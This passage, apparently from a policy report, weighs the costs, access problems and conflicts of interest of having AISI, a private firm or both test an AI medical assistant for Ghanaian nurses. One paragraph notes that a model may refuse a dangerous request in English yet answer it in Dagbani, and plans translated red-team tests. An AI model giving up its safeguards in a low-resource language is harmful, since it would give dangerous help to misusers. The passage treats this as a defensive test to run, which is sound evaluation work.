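|---|---|---|---|
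| Cost | About £451,000 | About £811,000 | About £493,000 |
| Speed, with six testers | Ten weeks, after AISI finds the staff | 16 weeks, after a firm is accredited | Under ten weeks, if AISI prepares its part at the same time |
| Access | AISI may have the model already, but not for this purpose | The firm needs its own agreement with the developer | The supplier opens its system to the firm, and the developer must approve AISI's summary |
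| Main conflict of interest | Britain may not want to upset Ghana or the developer | The firm may want work from the developer | AISI needs the developer's goodwill, and the firm may want more work from the supplier |

Using private firms for everything costs the most because a firm would have to repeat severe-risk tests that AISI has already done, which adds about £343,000. A firm could spread that cost by selling the results to several ministries if the developer allowed it.

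Having AISI do everything appears cheapest, but only because the example doesn't require it to earn a return. If the Treasury made it earn the same 10% as a private firm, the first and third designs would cost the same. Using local staff would make a bigger difference. If people in Ghana did the language tests and clinic trial for half the daily cost, the third design would cost about £341,000. AISI could hire them too, but a firm based in Accra would find it easier to recruit nurses and Dagbani speakers, and to go back when the supplier updated the assistant.

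The access problems differ more than the costs. The supplier can show its instructions and records to any tester, but the American developer has to approve deeper tests of its model. If the developer refused, AISI could not share what it knew, and the private firm could test only the public version. The ministry could still find out whether the assistant gives correct doses in Twi.

Dividing the work also makes conflicts of interest easier to manage, provided the ministry chooses and pays the firm. The supplier would much prefer to choose its own tester, but the ministry should not allow this. AISI advises UKAS on whether the firm is competent, so it should also avoid competing for the firm's part of the job.

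Testing a model's safeguards in local languages requires both AISI and the private firm. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in Dagbani. AISI knows which requests are dangerous but probably has no Dagbani speakers. The firm has speakers but no weapons experts, so AISI could write the requests and the firm's speakers could translate them in a secure room.

The ministry may not need to pay for a full severe-risk report. If criminals can already use the American model, they could misuse it whether or not Ghana's nurses have the assistant. The ministry has more control over the dangers its own purchase would create, such as the assistant giving a wrong dose in Ewe or leaking patients' HIV results. A private firm with local clinicians could test for both without AISI.
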